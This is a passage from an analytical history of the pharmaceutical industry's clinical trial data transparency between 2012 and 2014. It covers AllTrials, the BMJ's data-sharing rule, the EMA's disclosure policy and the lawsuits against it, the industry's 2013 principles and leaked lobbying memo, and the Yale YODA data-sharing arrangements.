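Ben Goldacre's *Bad Pharma*, published in September 2012, used the Tamiflu story as part of a broader case against the industry. An extract, Scientific American's *Trial sans Error*, argues that company-funded trials tend to favour the company's drug, and that researchers had documented this thoroughly but no one had taken effective action. The British industry association replied that the book's examples of bad practice were historical. Its American counterpart, PhRMA, issued a statement against the book in February 2013.

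The *BMJ* supported the campaign that October in an editorial, *Clinical trial data for all drugs in current use* (2012), which quoted Goldacre. The journal announced that from January 2013 it would consider a trial of a drug or device only if its authors promised to share the patient-level data on reasonable request. The rule applied to both academic and commercial trials.

The registration rule of 2005 had shown how much power the leading journals had over drug companies when they acted together. But the *BMJ* was acting almost alone on data sharing, and it published very few industry-sponsored drug trials. Godlee and Groves (2012), in *The new BMJ policy on sharing data from drug and device trials*, admitted that only six of the 226 research papers it had published so far that year were main reports of drug trials, and only one of those had an industry sponsor. A company that disliked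 the data-sharing rule could send its paper elsewhere. Loder and Groves (2015), in *The BMJ requires data sharing on request for all trials*, were pleased to report that all the authors had agreed to the rule and that the journal had never had to reject a paper for breaking it. But anyone unwilling to agree may not have submitted a paper.

The international committee of medical journal editors, which had made the registration rule work, declined to follow in 2012. Money may be part of the reason. The *PLOS Medicine* editors observed in *Getting More Generous with the Truth* that some journals depended heavily on selling reprints of companies' trial articles, so the journals that companies most needed stood to lose income. In 2016 the committee proposed compulsory sharing of patient-level data but settled for requiring a data-sharing plan, which does not ensure that anyone shares data, as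 Naudet and colleagues complain in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*. Between 2012 and 2014, journals therefore put little direct pressure on companies to release patient-level data.

### What AllTrials demanded

AllTrials started in January 2013. Its founders included Goldacre, the *BMJ*, Cochrane and the charity Sense About Science. In a document explaining its aims, AllTrials distinguished four levels of information: the fact that a trial has taken place, a summary of its results, a full report, and patient-level data. It made demands about the first three:

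- Researchers should register every trial before recruiting the first participant, and should go back and register past trials of treatments still in use.
- They should post summary results on the register within a year of the trial's end. For past trials of medicines still in use, they should do it now.
- Anyone who has produced a full report, such as a CSR, should publish it. They may first remove patient-level data and the narratives of side effects.

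On the fourth level, the campaign wrote that it was "not calling for individual patient data to be made publicly available". It did see value in sharing such data, for example to find out which patients respond better to a treatment. It also wanted researchers to be able to request anything a company had cut from a CSR, and companies to grant every reasonable request. Patient-level data was still a marginal concern for the campaign, which focused on missing trials and unpublished CSRs.

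GSK signed on 5 February 2013 and claimed that its October pledge went further than the campaign's call. The pledge did go further in the kind of data it covered, but it did not include publishing CSRs, which GSK promised only when it signed. It would post a medicine's CSRs once regulators had approved the medicine, or GSK had abandoned it, and the results had been published. It also planned to post older reports dating back to the company's formation in 2000, starting with those for its most prescribed drugs. GSK expected this to take a dedicated team several years.

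Pfizer's December 2013 policy let researchers request patient-level data through a new portal, but the company would publish only synopses of its clinical study reports (CSRs), according to PMLive's *Pfizer ups the ante on clinical transparency*. AllTrials called this "unacceptable". Goldacre also objected that the policy left out trials of unapproved uses, which Pfizer had paid fines for promoting.

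| | CSRs | Patient-level data |
|---|---|---|
| AllTrials' demand, 2013 | Public, with patients' details removed | No call for public release |
| *BMJ*'s condition, January 2013 | Not covered | On reasonable request |
| GSK, October 2012 and February 2013 | Public after approval or abandonment | On request |
| Pfizer, December 2013 | Public synopses only | On request, once a drug has been on sale for 24 months or Pfizer has discontinued it |

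### Why offer patient-level data more readily than reports?

The companies' preference for sharing patient-level data rather than clinical study reports (CSRs) seems odd at first. Patient-level data is more detailed and more sensitive, so a company with something to hide should want to release it last.

This is probably because the two came with different conditions. Anyone can read a public CSR, including rivals, journalists and lawyers looking for clients. With controlled access, the company or its panel knows who is asking for patient-level data and why, and can refuse. Companies had some reason to worry about rivals, because competitors had filed most of the early CSR requests to the EMA, as Mello and colleagues noted.

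A CSR is also easier to use against a company than patient-level data. A reader can check it against the journal article for missing side effects, as Maund and colleagues did with duloxetine. Reanalysing patient-level data takes a statistician, a plan and usually many months, so few people will try. A company can also wait for a request before it prepares patient-level data, but publishing its past CSRs means editing all of them, whether or not anyone wants to read them. Roche told the Cochrane reviewers that one report on a large trial typically ran to 2,000 or 3,000 pages.

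Industry representatives openly preferred to decide on data release case by case. At the EMA's workshop in November 2012, a speaker for the European trade association, EFPIA, asked the agency to take account of the product, the data and the method of release. She also warned against releasing data on drugs that regulators had rejected, because a company might want to apply again.

There is also an innocent explanation. Patients' records need protection even without names, so it would not have been sensible to ask companies to publish them all online. Groves (2013) argued in *Data sharing* that meaningful reuse of a trial depends on patient-level data and the statistical code, and that it is reasonable to release these on request through an independent panel. She was deputy editor of the *BMJ*, which had helped to found AllTrials. So a company that offered patient-level data on request was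 doing what one of the campaign's founders had asked authors to do.

This explanation works well for GSK, which promised both. It works less well for Pfizer, because protecting patients does not explain why a company would publish a synopsis when it could publish a CSR with patients' details removed.

### Did the campaign persuade any company?

AllTrials cannot have caused GSK's pledge of October 2012, because the campaign did not exist yet. The *BMJ* announced its new rule on 29 October, after the pledge, and Godlee sent her letter to Roche's director on 11 October, the same day Witty gave his speech. *Bad Pharma* came out only a few weeks before the pledge, which is enough time to bring an announcement forward but hardly enough to plan a new policy on trial data.

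There is a much stronger case that the campaign influenced GSK's promise on CSRs. The promise closely matched the campaign's third demand, and Pharmafile's *GSK announces AllTrials support* (2013) reports that Goldacre met Witty on the Friday before GSK signed. An industry blogger quoted in RAPS's *GSK to Publish Results of All Clinical Trials Conducted since Company's Founding* (2013) called the promise a "major surprise" and said no law would have required it any time soon. Goldacre thought GSK had already spent a lot of time on the practical details, so the company may have been willing before he asked. But the campaign probably affected at least the promise's timing and framing.

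Roche made its offer in April 2013, after more than three years of requests and five months of published emails. The reviewers probably would not have got the Tamiflu reports without that persistence, but Roche was also under other pressure by then. The EMA had begun infringement proceedings against Roche in October 2012 over its handling of side-effect reports, and in November the agency had committed to publishing trial data. GSK had decided to give the reviewers 30 CSRs on Relenza, which made Roche look worse than its direct competitor.

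Few companies followed GSK in signing. In mid-2013 Tim Horn, writing for the HIV magazine *POZ*, found that GSK was the only major drug company on AllTrials' list of supporters. Boehringer Ingelheim had moved towards sharing without endorsing the campaign. Three other companies missing from the list later offered patient-level data, Pfizer on its own portal, Johnson & Johnson through Yale, and Eli Lilly through the portal that several companies shared. More than 700 organisations eventually joined AllTrials. The campaign's page *Why this matters* still gives GSK as its example of a commercial supporter, which suggests that few others signed.

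Companies also learned from each other. In 2013 the Danish firm LEO Pharma promised to publish results back to 1990 and to provide patient-level data on request back to 2000. By then GSK had been telling LEO and others about its own approach, according to Myrddin in *All Trials Registered-All Results Reported*, a post on a patients' forum. Pfizer compared its policy with the principles that the American and European trade associations had issued in July 2013, and said it met or exceeded them. Neither LEO nor Pfizer needed AllTrials' endorsement to do this. A later *BMJ* analysis, *Are manufacturers sharing data as promised?*, suggested only that policies like AstraZeneca's "may indicate" growing pressure from campaigners.

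The campaign probably influenced GSK's decision on clinical study reports and helped to change Roche's position on Tamiflu. Its effect on the other companies' programmes for sharing patient-level data is harder to see. It may well have made it embarrassing to do nothing, but most companies responded with a different kind of disclosure from the one campaigners demanded.

### Investors and governments as customers

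In July 2015, 85 asset managers and pension funds also backed the campaign, 65 of them British local authority pension funds. Together they managed more than €3.5 trillion, according to BioWorld's *EU's data transparency initiative for Alltrials expanding to U.S*, though that figure covers all their assets, not just their drug company shares. The investors wrote to the companies they invested in, asking them to register past and current trials, publish methods and results, and post summaries within a year. They also asked companies to help independent researchers get patient-level data, which AllTrials itself had not demanded.

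The investors' reasons were financial. BNP Paribas Investment Partners, which organised the group, estimated that late-stage trial results account for around 30% of a drug company's value on average, so hidden results can mislead shareholders as well as doctors. The argument is good, but the investors did not threaten to sell their shares. They also got involved too late to have influenced anything GSK, Pfizer or Johnson & Johnson had done by January 2014.

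Governments had more direct leverage because they were buying the drugs, but Britain had bought its Tamiflu without making access to the full reports a condition of the sale. A British parliamentary committee examined the stockpiles and recommended that NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for, obtain full methods and results for every treatment it reviews. UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* adds that NICE should pass this information on to outside researchers. The committee didn't report until January 2014, but its inquiry was public well before that, and the National Audit Office had noted in 2013 that NICE lacked the legal power to demand such information.

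### Was patient-level sharing a distraction?

Goldacre came to think that the industry was wasting money on sharing patient-level data, according to Pink Sheet's *Goldacre Clashes With Pharma Over Trial Data Transparency*. Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, including Goldacre, wrote in *Focus on sharing individual patient data distracts from other ways of improving trial transparency* (2017) that patient-level data had "hijacked" the discussion. They had found 76 articles on sharing trial data in the six leading general medical journals, and 64 of them discussed patient-level data without mentioning registration, protocols or summary results. This simpler information was still missing for many trials, and companies could supply it without panels, contracts or secure websites.

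The industry answered that it was proud of going beyond what the law required and hoped the data would help answer new research questions. Loder and Groves had made a stronger case in 2015, arguing that most of the cost comes from preparing a trial's data for the first time, so each further use adds value at little extra expense. Their argument holds only if researchers use the data.

Goldacre is right to put posting summary results ahead of sharing patient-level data. A doctor who doesn't know that a trial took place cannot ask for its patient-level data, and posting a summary is cheap. But in some of the worst cases, including Vioxx and Avandia, outsiders needed patient-level data to check the danger properly. A company that closed its data-sharing platform also probably wouldn't spend the savings on posting old results, since it could already have afforded both.

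## Were the 2013 industry principles meant to forestall the European regulator?

AllTrials could embarrass a drug company, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) could publish the company's documents. The EMA already held the clinical study reports (CSRs) that companies had filed to get their medicines approved, and in June 2013 it proposed to put most of each future report online. A month later the American and European trade associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, issued their joint commitments on data sharing, the 2013 principles. The associations described these as an alternative to the European plans, so they clearly had the regulator in mind, but it is harder to say how much of the companies' behaviour this explains.

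### How the EMA came to release companies' reports

European Union law gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU bodies, including those received from outsiders. The European Medicines Agency can refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The agency does not need the company's consent to release a document. Even so, it treated trial reports as confidential until 2010.

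In June 2007, two Copenhagen researchers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the reports on 15 placebo-controlled trials of the anti-obesity drugs orlistat and rimonabant. As they recount in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency*, the EMA refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. It later added that the documents on one of the drugs filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each, too many to check for personal details.

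The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. EU courts had ruled that an agency may withhold a document only if disclosure would "specifically and actually" harm a protected interest, and the EMA had not explained the harm. The ombudsman's staff inspected the files in October 2009 and found no information about the drugs' composition or other commercial secrets. He recommended releasing them in May 2010, and the EMA agreed that August.

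The EMA then extended the approach to other medicines. The European Ombudsman said in *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy* (2010) that the agency had given "wider effect" to his recommendations in this case and in one about side-effect reports on an acne drug. By April 2013, the agency had released more than 1.9 million pages on request, according to its own press release (European Medicines Agency, 2013). Companies could therefore see that the agency was willing to disclose their reports against their wishes.

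The EMA had less power over patient-level data. It held the listings in the appendices to CSRs, but EFPIA's *Submission of comments on 'Policy 0070'* (2013) pointed out that companies did not have to submit the electronic datasets or the programs used to analyse them. The EMA would have had to make companies submit these before it could share them.

### A policy with a timetable

Under the 2010 policy, the EMA released reports only on request. It next planned to publish them without waiting for requests. Gaffney (2013), in *As EMA Inches Toward Clinical Transparency, EFPIA Calls for Agency to Watch*, dates the first news of this plan to July 2012, three months before GSK's pledge. The EMA's senior medical officer, Hans-Georg Eichler, told Reuters that July that he hoped everybody would learn that "daylight is the best disinfectant".

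At the workshop in November 2012, Eichler called the process "irreversible" and presented a timetable, which appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Access to clinical-trial data and transparency*. Five advisory groups, open to industry, would report by the end of April 2013. The agency would publish a draft by the end of June, and the final policy would take effect on 1 January 2014.

EFPIA replied in its statement that day, *EMA clinical-trials data and transparency workshop 22 November* (2012), that each company would continue to "make its own judgements" about what to disclose, and it offered no common industry policy. Its director general, Richard Bergström, thought there were too many contentious legal and policy issues for a single approach across the EU. Eight months later, EFPIA had its own single approach for both the EU and the United States.

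### AbbVie and InterMune go to court

Two American companies meanwhile tried to stop the EMA from releasing reports on request. On 14 January 2013 the agency decided to give a third party documents on the use of AbbVie's drug Humira to treat Crohn's disease, and AbbVie sued on 29 January, according to an order of the General Court (2013). InterMune sued on 11 February over Esbriet, its drug for a lung disease, according to a later order of the General Court (2014). The law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *Interim relief granted in challenge to EMA's decision* (2013) that the party requesting InterMune's documents was a competitor.

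These were the first legal challenges to the 2010 policy. On 25 April the court's president ordered the EMA to withhold the disputed documents until the court had decided the cases. The orders did not cover anything else, and the agency said it would continue to draft its publication policy. But the *BMJ* reported in *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013) that the EMA was refusing to release trial data on approved drugs because its lawyers feared more lawsuits. A higher judge annulled the orders later that year, but the agency did not immediately release the documents, according to BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing* (2013).

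On 6 May, PhRMA and EFPIA asked to join the case on AbbVie's side. They argued that the case raised a question of principle for the whole industry, because the EMA no longer regarded clinical data as commercially confidential. The British Medical Association applied to support the EMA. The EMA opposed some of the other industry bodies that wanted to join, pointing out that their own members had asked it for similar documents.

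By then the associations were also working on their voluntary commitment, which Bergström said in eyeforpharma's *Richard Bergström Explains Transatlantic Joint Principles for Clinical Data Sharing* had been in planning "since at least April". AbbVie's case was about whether a regulator could release a company's documents over its objections. A company can oppose that while offering to share data on its own terms, so the court case and the planned commitment were not necessarily inconsistent.

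### The two sets of rules compared

The European Medicines Agency published its draft policy, *Publication and access to clinical-trial data*, on 24 June 2013. The agency took the position that clinical trial data is generally not commercially confidential, and that public health outweighs any confidentiality. It sorted the contents of a company's application into three categories. A few sections, such as studies of how the body absorbs a particular formulation, might contain trade secrets, and the agency would not publish those if the company could justify the claim. Anyone would be able to download most of the rest. Patient-level data would be available through controlled access.

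The associations published *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* on 24 July. The two documents compare as follows:

| | EMA draft, June 2013 | Industry principles, July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| CSRs | Most of each report free to download | Synopsis public, full report on request |
| Patient-level data | On request | On request |
| Who decides on requests | The EMA, without judging the applicant's competence or analysis plan | The company, with a review board that includes outsiders |
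| Competitors | May apply, but may not use the data to get a drug approved outside the EU | The company may refuse them |
| Rejected or withdrawn applications | Included | Not included |
| Enforcement | The agency releases the data itself, and applicants sign a binding contract | Each company certifies on a website that it has suitable procedures |

The largest difference is over clinical study reports (CSRs). The EMA would have published trial protocols, tables of results and, with identifying details removed, accounts of deaths and other serious events. The associations chose synopses, which are only summaries, and justified this by the size of applications, which often run to millions of pages. That size does not explain why a company could not post the reports, though it is a good reason not to expect patients to read them all.

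Under both documents, researchers who wanted patient-level data had to explain what they wanted it for and promise not to identify patients or pass the data on. But the EMA would have granted access to anyone based in the EU who proved their identity and accepted its conditions. It would have invited them to submit an analysis plan without requiring one. Under the principles, a company would assess the hypothesis, the analysis plan, and the team's qualifications, funding and any conflicts of interest, including "potential competitive use of the data".

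The principles did not require companies' review boards to be independent, although reporters often described them that way. Peter Doshi, one of the Cochrane reviewers of Tamiflu, pointed out that August in *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood* that a board only had to include some people who were not employees. The principles did not specify how many, and did not bar outside members from having financial ties to the company. Companies did have to publish the outside members' names and any existing relationships with them. The board's members would only "participate" in reviewing requests, so a company could comply fully and still make every decision itself.

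PhRMA's president, John Castellani, told reporters that companies would have to disclose any requests they rejected (Gaffney, 2013, *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency, but Principles Fall Short*). That would have been a useful check, but the published principles, which Gaffney says fall short of the EMA's proposal, require companies only to describe their review process and identify the board's outside members.

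Enforcement of the principles was weak too. Bergström said that American antitrust law was one reason they were voluntary, and that EFPIA planned to make them binding on its own members later. The EMA hardly needed to enforce disclosure against companies, because it would release the documents itself. But it had to find a way to control applicants once they had downloaded patient-level data, and EFPIA reasonably asked what penalty applicants would face for breaking their contracts.

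Neither document did much about older drugs. The EMA's draft applied only to data submitted after it took effect, and left older reports to the existing request system. The principles covered synopses filed from January 2014 and, as EFPIA (2014) confirmed when they came into force, patient-level data on medicines approved after that date. Castellani said that patients in older trials might not have consented to sharing, and that many older drugs were still being studied. But GSK and Roche had included past trials in their own policies, so consent cannot have been an obstacle everywhere. Doshi noted that even those policies left out trials of unapproved uses.

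### What the leaked memo shows

On 21 July, three days before the associations published the principles, the *Guardian* reported on a leaked EFPIA memo about "mobilising" patient groups. Pharmafile's *Secret EFPIA memo on data transparency leaked* (2013) says that a drug company employee leaked the memo, which had gone to directors and lawyers at companies including Roche, Merck, Pfizer, GSK and Novartis. The full text appears in eyeforpharma's *The Devil is in the Detail*.

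The first part of the memo has the heading "Forthcoming industry commitment, incl advocacy". It reports that EFPIA's board had approved the principles and that PhRMA's board would vote in two weeks. It then sets out an advocacy plan, already under way, with four strands:

- Mobilise patient groups to express concern that unscientific reuse of data could endanger public health.
- Work with scientific associations on the industry's commitment and on concerns about reuse.
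- Work with other industries that also worried about the release of trade secrets.
- Over the long term, build a network of academics across Europe who could counter misuse of data.

One team coordinated both the commitment and the advocacy. According to the rest of the memo, someone at Lilly would lead the reply to the EMA's draft, someone at Pfizer was leading the associations' intervention in AbbVie's case, and EFPIA would lobby on a clinical trials law then before the European Parliament and Council. EFPIA wanted to delete a line in the law's preamble saying that CSRs do not generally contain commercially confidential information, though it could accept the line as a fallback.

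The leak did not cause the principles. EFPIA's board had approved them on 24 June, almost four weeks before the *Guardian*'s story, and PhRMA's board approved them on 18 July. The announcement was already planned for the week of 22 July in the memo, which dates from around the start of July. Gaffney called the principles an "abrupt about-face" because they appeared just after the leak. That is a fair description compared with EFPIA's position the previous November, but the industry did not change its position in the week of the leak.

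The principles were a response to a rule that everyone expected. They cannot have been a response to the wording of the EMA's draft, because EFPIA's board approved them on the day the EMA published it. But the associations had known the timetable since November, EFPIA had contributed to the advisory groups, and the EMA had published those groups' advice at the end of April.

Bergström told eyeforpharma that the *Guardian* had taken the memo out of context. He said it described how the associations would make their commitment work, which required support from patients, scientists and the EMA. He added that the *Guardian* had left out the strand about scientific associations, that "mobilising" was ordinary office language, and that EFPIA had told the newspaper about the forthcoming announcement. The *Guardian*'s correspondent, Ian Sample, replied that he had asked which patient groups the industry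 was mobilising and why, and had received only a general statement. Sample also said some recipients of the memo were uncomfortable with the strategy.

Bergström was right that the memo was about more than patient groups, and eyeforpharma's writer sided with him. But his account strengthens the link between the principles and the lobbying, because he presented them as parts of the same project. His account is also hard to reconcile with the memo's wording. He said the associations wanted to hear what patient groups thought, but the memo specified the concern those groups were to express.

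GSK said it did not support the approach, and Roche said that to its knowledge it had not been involved in mobilising patient groups, according to PMLiVE's *Leaked EFPIA memo reveals transparency strategy*. Goldacre objected that companies were claiming credit for openness while belonging to an association that lobbied against it. It is not clear that the plan to recruit patients made much progress. The European Patients' Forum, an umbrella group, knew of no genuine patient organisation that opposed publishing all trial results, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EFPIA and PhRMA Accused of Mobilising Patients Against EU Trial Transparency Plans*.

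### Were the industry's worries reasonable?

The associations gave three main reasons for opposing the EMA's draft: patients' privacy, poor reanalysis and trade secrets. All three had some substance.

Bergström worried that the short accounts of individual patients in CSRs could reveal who the patients were. For example, a reader might be able to identify a 35-year-old in Greater London with a rare disease who had a certain side effect. Some trials in rare diseases have 25 patients or fewer. The EMA shared the concern, so it proposed controlled access for patient-level data, but it thought companies could edit these accounts well enough to publish them. Bergström thought that would take too much manual work. Even if he was right, privacy did not justify publishing only a synopsis, because a company could have removed the accounts and published the rest of the report, as AllTrials had suggested.

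In an editorial quoted in Pharmacy Times' *Pharmaceutical Trade Groups Endorse Data Sharing, with Conditions* (2013), Castellani warned that reanalysis could lead to "second guessing of the expert decisions of national regulators". Disclosure is partly meant to allow such second-guessing, because regulators can make mistakes. EFPIA had a better argument, since senior European regulators, including the EMA's own director, had written in 2012 that unrestricted access to full datasets could lead to misleading papers and unfounded health scares. They had suggested asking for a full analysis plan first, but the EMA's draft made the plan optional. At the November workshop, Goldacre answered that medicine was already full of bad analyses and that anyone could challenge them if the protocols and data were public.

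The worry about trade secrets is the hardest to assess from outside. EFPIA repeated its concerns about rivals using a company's data to win approval abroad and about rejected drugs that a company might resubmit. In the interim rulings, the court's president had found that the claim of confidentiality was not "entirely unfounded". But the ombudsman's staff had read the reports on two drugs and found no secrets, and the EMA told the court that industry bodies had not shown any harm from almost two million released pages. EFPIA's request for a case-by-case review before release was reasonable, but such a review did not require companies to control access to everything else.

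Still, the industry could have believed all of this and also wanted to pre-empt the EMA, because a company that thinks a rule will damage research has more reason to try to prevent it.

### How strong is the case for pre-emption?

Pre-emption means acting voluntarily to prevent, delay or soften a rule. The associations came close to saying that this was their aim. In the press release announcing the principles, Bergström called them "a responsible alternative to other proposals" in the EU (quoted by EFPIA, 2013). A PhRMA representative told Pharmacy Times that they were a responsible alternative to the EMA's proposal, and Pfizer (2013) used almost the same words in a statement that week. The phrase was probably an agreed line, so the three statements amount to one piece of evidence, but that evidence is the organisations' own description of their purpose.

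EFPIA was even more direct in its comments on the EMA's draft policy. It asked the agency to consider what the policy would add to the principles, and "strongly" encouraged the agency to adopt the principles. It maintained that patient-level datasets were the industry's responsibility, and suggested that the agency either revise the draft substantially or wait for the AbbVie and InterMune cases to finish. When asked whether the associations would support a law requiring companies to follow the principles, Castellani said one would be "unnecessary".

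Later testimony points the same way. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Data Unleashed* (2016), Patrick Homer and Matt Gross described how attitudes changed over a series of industry forums that began in October 2013. At first, companies saw merit in sharing but also many ways it could go wrong. Then they wanted to act "before external entities impose a data-sharing framework on us", and later they became enthusiastic about leading the way. Homer and Gross worked for SAS, the software firm that organised the forums and ran a data-sharing platform, so they knew the people involved but had an interest in presenting the story as progress. They were summarising the general mood rather than quoting any particular company, and the first forum took place after the associations had issued the principles. Their account is useful mainly because it suggests that companies' motives changed over time.

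The associations probably did not expect to stop the EMA altogether. Bergström admitted that the principles came "quite late" and said he hoped they would "shape the debate". The associations could more realistically aim to soften or delay the policy, and the memo's fallback position on the clinical trials law shows that EFPIA was thinking in those terms. The EMA adopted its final policy in October 2014, nearly a year later than planned, but the associations' objections and the lawsuits also put pressure on it, so the delay is weak evidence that the principles worked.

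The associations faced other pressures in 2013. Pink Sheet's *Clinical Data Disclosure* reports that PhRMA opposed an FDA proposal to release data with the identities of patients and products masked. AllTrials was gaining support, and GSK had already opened its portal. The principles also included promises that had little to do with the EMA's draft, such as giving trial participants a summary of the results. But if the associations had mainly wanted to satisfy AllTrials, they would have promised what the campaign wanted most, which was to publish full CSRs and include past trials. They promised neither, and offered full CSRs only to researchers who applied. They offered patient-level data on the same terms, which answered the EMA's argument that outsiders should be able to reanalyse trials but left companies in control of access.

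There is a strong case that the principles themselves were meant to forestall the European regulator. PhRMA's earlier commitments had covered only the conduct of trials and the communication of their results, and as late as November 2012 EFPIA wanted each company to decide for itself about data sharing. The approaching EMA policy best explains why the two associations agreed on a common commitment by the following summer.

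The wish to forestall the regulator is a weaker explanation for what individual companies did. Bergström called the principles a "minimum standard" and expected some members, such as GSK, to go further. A minimum standard matters most to companies that would otherwise do less, so the associations may have had a different motive from their most willing members. GSK had made its pledge nine months earlier, and the principles did not require any company to give up control over its own data.

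## Why did Johnson & Johnson let Yale decide who sees its data?

The 2013 principles let each company decide who could use its trial data. In January 2014 Johnson & Johnson handed that decision to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, a group at Yale's medical school, and kept no veto. Neither the principles nor any law called for this, and GSK, which had moved first, still relied on a panel it had appointed. YODA had worked for only one company before, the device maker Medtronic, which came to Yale when surgeons and senators were attacking its research.

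### Medtronic and Infuse

Medtronic sold Infuse, a genetically engineered protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to fuse two vertebrae without cutting bone from the patient's hip. The FDA approved it in 2002 for use in the lower back, and sales reached nearly $1 billion a year, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Long-awaited Yale study raises questions about integrity of previous studies* (2013).

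In June 2011 *The Spine Journal* devoted an issue to criticism of the product. Its reviewers had re-examined the 13 original studies and found that authors with financial ties to Medtronic had reported 10 to 50 times fewer complications than FDA reports and other documents contained. The complications included cancer, male sterility and bone growing where it shouldn't. In MPR News' *Senate committee report highly critical of Medtronic*, the journal's editor, Eugene Carragee, calls it "astounding" that the 13 studies had not linked a single complication to the product.

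The Senate Finance Committee began an investigation the same month. It concluded in October 2012 that Medtronic employees had edited, and in places written, journal articles about Infuse that did not disclose their role. According to the committee's *Baucus-Grassley Investigation into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies, Close Financial Ties with Researchers*, the company paid the physicians who wrote up its studies about $210 million over 14 years, and an employee advised in an email against publishing a full list of side effects. Medtronic denied influencing the articles improperly and said most of the money was for the physicians' intellectual property.

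Medtronic approached the Yale researchers, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). In August 2011 it agreed to pay Yale $2.5 million to commission two independent analyses of Infuse. Journal Watch's *Yale Receives $2.5 Million from Medtronic for Independent Evaluation of rhBMP-2* (2011) reports that the company also promised to put its Infuse trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, including the older ones that the 2007 law exempted. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist who had long campaigned for openness in clinical research, led the Yale project.

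Yale chose teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University. Each received the patient-level data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants. The teams did not communicate with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through Yale. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) discloses one exception to this separation, a Medtronic representative among the peer reviewers of the draft reports. Krumholz said the company had no say in who did the analyses and no control over the release of the findings.

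The results came out in June 2013. In this table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with Infuse than in the comparison group, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Pooled all types of fusion surgery | Analysed two types of surgery separately |
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) and 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
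| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that Infuse helped bones fuse but reduced pain too little to matter clinically, and that it caused more pain soon after surgery. Oregon found no proven advantage over a bone graft. The teams' estimates for fusion are closer than those conclusions suggest. Oregon split the trials by type of surgery, so each comparison had fewer patients and was less likely to detect a small difference. Few patients in either group developed cancer, the cases were of many different types, and by 48 months neither team could rule out chance as the cause of any difference between the groups.

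Oregon also reported "substantial evidence of reporting bias" in the articles Medtronic had sponsored. Medtronic said the analyses confirmed that Infuse was safe and effective.

Yale then opened the data to other researchers but received only four requests, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018). Yale approved all four. Two led to publications, and the other two applicants ran out of time. Nobody applied after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015. The two commissioned analyses had probably answered the most pressing questions already, so this was a poor test of demand. But it showed other companies that opening the data on a notorious product need not attract many hostile analysts.

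### How a request works

The agreement with Johnson & Johnson was much larger. It covered all the company's drug trials in patients, including old ones, and left out only the small phase 1 studies. Researchers could request CSRs as well as patient-level data. Yale began granting access in October 2014, and the company added trials of medical devices in 2015 and of consumer products in 2017.

A request goes through these steps:

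1. The researcher chooses trials from a public list. If a trial isn't on it, the researcher can ask Yale whether the company could supply the data.
2. The researcher completes a short training course and submits a proposal, which includes a hypothesis, an analysis plan, the members of the team, their funding and any conflicts of interest.
3. Clinical researchers at Yale review the proposal without seeing who wrote it or who is funding it. They check that its purpose is clear, that it would add to medical knowledge, and that the data could answer the question.
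4. Johnson & Johnson's staff, who don't see the names either, check the facts. They establish whether the trial recorded the necessary variables, whether they can remove identifying details, and whether someone at the company is already doing a similar analysis.
5. Yale makes the decision. It can call in outside experts if its own reviewers are unsure about the science.
6. Yale and the researcher's institution sign a data use agreement, which lasts a year and is renewable. The researcher promises not to identify patients, pass on the data or use it for anything outside the proposal.
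7. The company puts the data in a secure online workspace. The researcher can analyse it there and take away the results, but cannot download the data itself.
8. The researcher must make the findings public, preferably in a journal. If no article appears, Yale posts a summary of the results.

One applicant wanted to know why people had failed screening for trials in advanced cancers of the urinary and reproductive organs. The company said it had not recorded the reason in every case. Yale told the applicant, who decided to go ahead anyway. A company with a veto could have cited the missing reasons to refuse the request.

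Yale aims to decide on a request within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement, according to a guide for researchers, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. But when one applicant asked for data from all 123 trials then listed, Yale estimated that preparing it would take at least six months, and the applicant settled for the trials that were ready.

### What the company gave up and what it kept

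Johnson & Johnson gave up the power to reject researchers or their questions simply because it disliked them. It also gave up any say over what they publish. Researchers send their manuscripts to Yale, and the company cannot demand changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023).

Johnson & Johnson's own staff still prepare the data and remove identifying details, and the company pays for the workspace and Yale's time. This role gives it some influence over which trials' data researchers can get. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 unlisted trials, and 83 of them were unavailable. Usually the trial was still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier, was of a type the agreement didn't cover, or concerned a product without regulatory approval. In 11 cases a partner company had not agreed to share. These reasons are sensible, and Yale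 publishes them, but Johnson & Johnson is the main source of the facts behind them.

The rules also protect the company from the uses it would fear most. In *Johnson & Johnson appoints Yale project team to run data sharing scheme* (Kmietowicz, 2014), Krumholz said the industry worried that competitors would benefit, lawyers would take advantage, and incompetent scientists would draw the wrong conclusions. Yale's rules address each of these worries. Applicants may not use the data for commercial purposes or in litigation, and they have to set out their analysis in advance. They must also report any notable safety finding to the company, which has a legal duty to tell regulators about it. Ross and his co-authors admit that the ban on commercial use is a little vague, but it is far stricter than the practice of the EMA, which at the time released CSRs to competitors who asked for them.

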